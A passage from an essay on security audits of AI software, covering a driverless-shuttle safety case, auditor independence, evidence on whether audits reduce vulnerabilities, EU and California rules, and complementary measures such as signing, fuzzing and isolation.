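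There is also little public experience with the method. Trail of Bits announced a practice built around it in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023), but the two public AI engagements listed in its current sales material, the reviews of YOLOv7 and safetensors, are both security reviews of code. Khlaaf co-wrote the YOLOv7 report only months after her proposal. Methods from other groups also have gaps. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few resources for evaluating AI address both how people build and deploy a system and its outcomes.

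### A short case for a garden shuttle

Suppose the botanist's garden wants a driverless shuttle with a camera and an object detector. Its operating domain is one fixed route, in daylight and without heavy rain, at no more than 10 kilometres an hour. The main claim is that the shuttle brakes for people in its path reliably enough to be acceptably safe. That claim depends on several smaller claims all being true.

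| Smaller claim | Evidence needed | What a code audit adds |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stays within its domain | Tests of the speed limit, the route and the response to bad weather | Support, if the control code is in scope |
| The detector notices people | Trials in the garden, including children and wheelchair users | Nothing |
| The detector in the shuttle is the one the engineers tested | A check of the model file and a comparison after conversion | Strong support |
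| A malicious model or update can't take control | A review of the loader and the update process | Strong support, for the version and scope examined |
| The shuttle stops if the software crashes | Tests in which engineers crash it deliberately | Some support |
| Nobody can fool the camera with a printed pattern | Trials with such patterns | Very little |
| Someone repairs new flaws | A maintenance contract and a record of past repairs | Some support, from the auditors' view of development practice |

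The second claim needs far more evidence than an audit could supply. By the rule from the tests of language-model agents, 3,000 trials without a miss make a miss rate above 0.1% implausible. If 500 people a day cross in front of the shuttle, a rate of 0.1% would still mean one missed person every two days. The engineers would need many more trials, or a second sensor that can stop the shuttle by itself. If a laser scanner also missed one person in a thousand, and it and the camera failed independently, both would miss the same person only once in a million. But fog could blind both at once, so the real rate would be higher.

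Even so, the code audit is necessary. Khlaaf cites research in which a faulty calculation produced a value that was not a number, causing a vehicle to accelerate out of control. A thousand successful braking trials might never trigger such a fault. For the garden, the YOLOv7 report would be evidence against the claims about malicious files and crashes, because it describes the program as unsuitable for critical uses.

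### Models without a boundary

Unlike a shuttle with a route, a general-purpose language model seems to have no operating domain that anyone could assess, because its developer can't list every use. People use it for legal letters, medical questions and computer code, often on the same day.

Khlaaf replies that assessors should examine each intended use separately. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody certifies "vehicles" in general. She thinks it would be unproductive to wait until someone can evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

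This reply is convincing for companies that build products. The botanist can limit her email assistant to questions about plants, test it on those, and block it from visitors' accounts. The reply is less convincing for the developer who publishes the model, because strangers will decide how to use it. It also works badly for an agent such as OpenClaw, whose owner downloaded it because it would do any task. The best available claims about such an agent concern what it cannot do, such as empty a bank account it has no access to.

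The objection is also weak against claims about ordinary code. "No model file can make this loader run commands" means the same thing in a hospital as in a student's bedroom, and auditors can test it without knowing what the model is for. Finally, defining a domain helps only if someone enforces it. A company could have its chatbot assessed for booking appointments and then advertise it for medical advice.

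### Who pays and who may publish

Khlaaf calls independence crucial to auditing and criticises the US agency for leaving it out of its definition. She quotes IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical equipment, which defines a safety audit as a "systematic and independent examination".

Few audits of AI tools are independent in every respect. Trail of Bits announced the Gradio results in a joint post with its client. The post included the client's praise for the auditors and described the review as part of an ongoing relationship. A firm that hopes for a third contract has some reason to be lenient. But the post also disclosed a complete takeover of the client's server, so in this case they evidently published bad news despite the relationship. The review of YOLOv7 was unrequested and therefore free of that pressure.

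The right to publish probably matters more than who funds the audit. A promise to publish, made before the work starts, prevents an owner from withholding a report it dislikes. The owner can still influence the scope, however, and leave out a component where it expects trouble. Readers therefore need to know who chose the scope and why.

Independent auditors also need a standard to judge against. Khlaaf argues that legislatures and regulators should help decide how much risk is acceptable, because otherwise the companies with an interest in deploying AI will decide it themselves.

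### Do audits reduce later vulnerabilities?

Montazery (2023), of OSTIF, calls audits "an extremely effective tool" in *Independent Security Audit Impact Report*. OSTIF's *Amazon Web Services AWS Security Audit Impact Report* (2024) counts 88 vulnerabilities found and fixed in ten projects during 2023, 19 of them high or critical. Its *50th audit milestone* reports over 130 CVEs or serious flaws found for just under $3 million, or about $23,000 each. These are good results, but they don't show how many flaws remained or whether the projects had fewer problems afterwards.

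The only direct comparison of audited and unaudited projects again comes from DeFi. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (2022) reports that attackers hit 23 of 563 audited projects (4.1%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.5%), and concludes that an audit can cut the average risk by a factor of four. The gap is too large to be chance, but the audits may not have caused all of it. Teams that pay for an audit are probably more careful in other ways, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

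The share of attacks that hit audited projects doesn't show whether audits work unless we also know what share of all projects had been audited. In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, 48% of 218 incidents affected audited projects, the kind of figure commonly used to argue against audits. In the 2022 data, audited projects were 41% of those attacked but 73% of all projects, so they were attacked at a lower rate than unaudited ones.

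Counting vulnerabilities can make good security practices look harmful. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) found that packages with better security practices had more reported vulnerabilities. A likely reason is that careful maintainers look for flaws and publish them, though the study couldn't separate this from other explanations.

No published study of AI tools, or of any other software outside blockchain, appears to compare the later vulnerabilities of audited projects with those of similar unaudited ones. A fund that can't afford to audit every suitable project could run a fair test by choosing among them by lottery. Two years later, it could have the same language model search all the projects, audited and unaudited, with the same effort, and compare the number of serious flaws found. This count would miss some benefits. For instance, if an audit led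 a project to isolate its file parser, the parser might have as many bugs as before but do less harm.

Audits probably lower the risk of an attack on an AI tool, because they lead to real flaws being fixed, but nobody yet knows by how much.

### What laws and standards require

Several laws and standards now call for evidence about the security of software or AI, but seldom require an audit of the kind described here.

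The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also assess a product's risks, document how it meets the Act's requirements, and supply security updates. Most may assess compliance themselves, but some higher-risk products need an assessment by an outside body. Manufacturers must also take care when they build in open-source components, and a published audit could help show that they did.

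The Act exempts people who give software away outside any commercial activity. It sets lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines and needn't commission an audit.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure and, where appropriate, protected against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A code audit supports compliance with only some of these requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

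Standards bodies have produced more detailed guidance. EN 304 223, from the European body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, including security tests before release. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Where a law requires an audit of such a company, the auditor checks whether it follows its own rules. This is close to the older meaning of "audit" in NIST's glossary, and a company could pass such an audit while running its models on an outdated version of vLLM.

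### Signatures, fuzzing, isolation and repairs

Other measures can cover some of what an audit doesn't. A digital signature on a model file lets a user confirm who published the file and that nobody has altered it since. This helps ensure that the deployed model is the one that was tested. Trail of Bits found that Gradio lacked even a basic integrity check for the program it downloaded to create share links. However, a signature doesn't show that a file is harmless, and an attacker who steals the publisher's key can sign any file.

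Continuous fuzzing partly makes up for an audit's limited time and its focus on one version, because it keeps testing after the auditors leave and the code changes. The fuzz tests for Gradio found real problems during the audit, and the team kept the tests.

Isolation reduces the harm from flaws that nobody has found. If a user converts strangers' models in a container without passwords or network access, a malicious file can spoil the conversion but can't steal passwords or send data out. Agents are harder to isolate, but their owners can still give them a separate account and require approval before they send anything.

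Funded maintenance may be the most valuable addition, given the backlog of unrepaired flaws. Funders could consider the reply OSTIF received on the vLLM forum when planning an audit. With money for nine engineer-weeks, they might pay for six weeks of searching for flaws and three of repairs, and accept a shorter list of findings.
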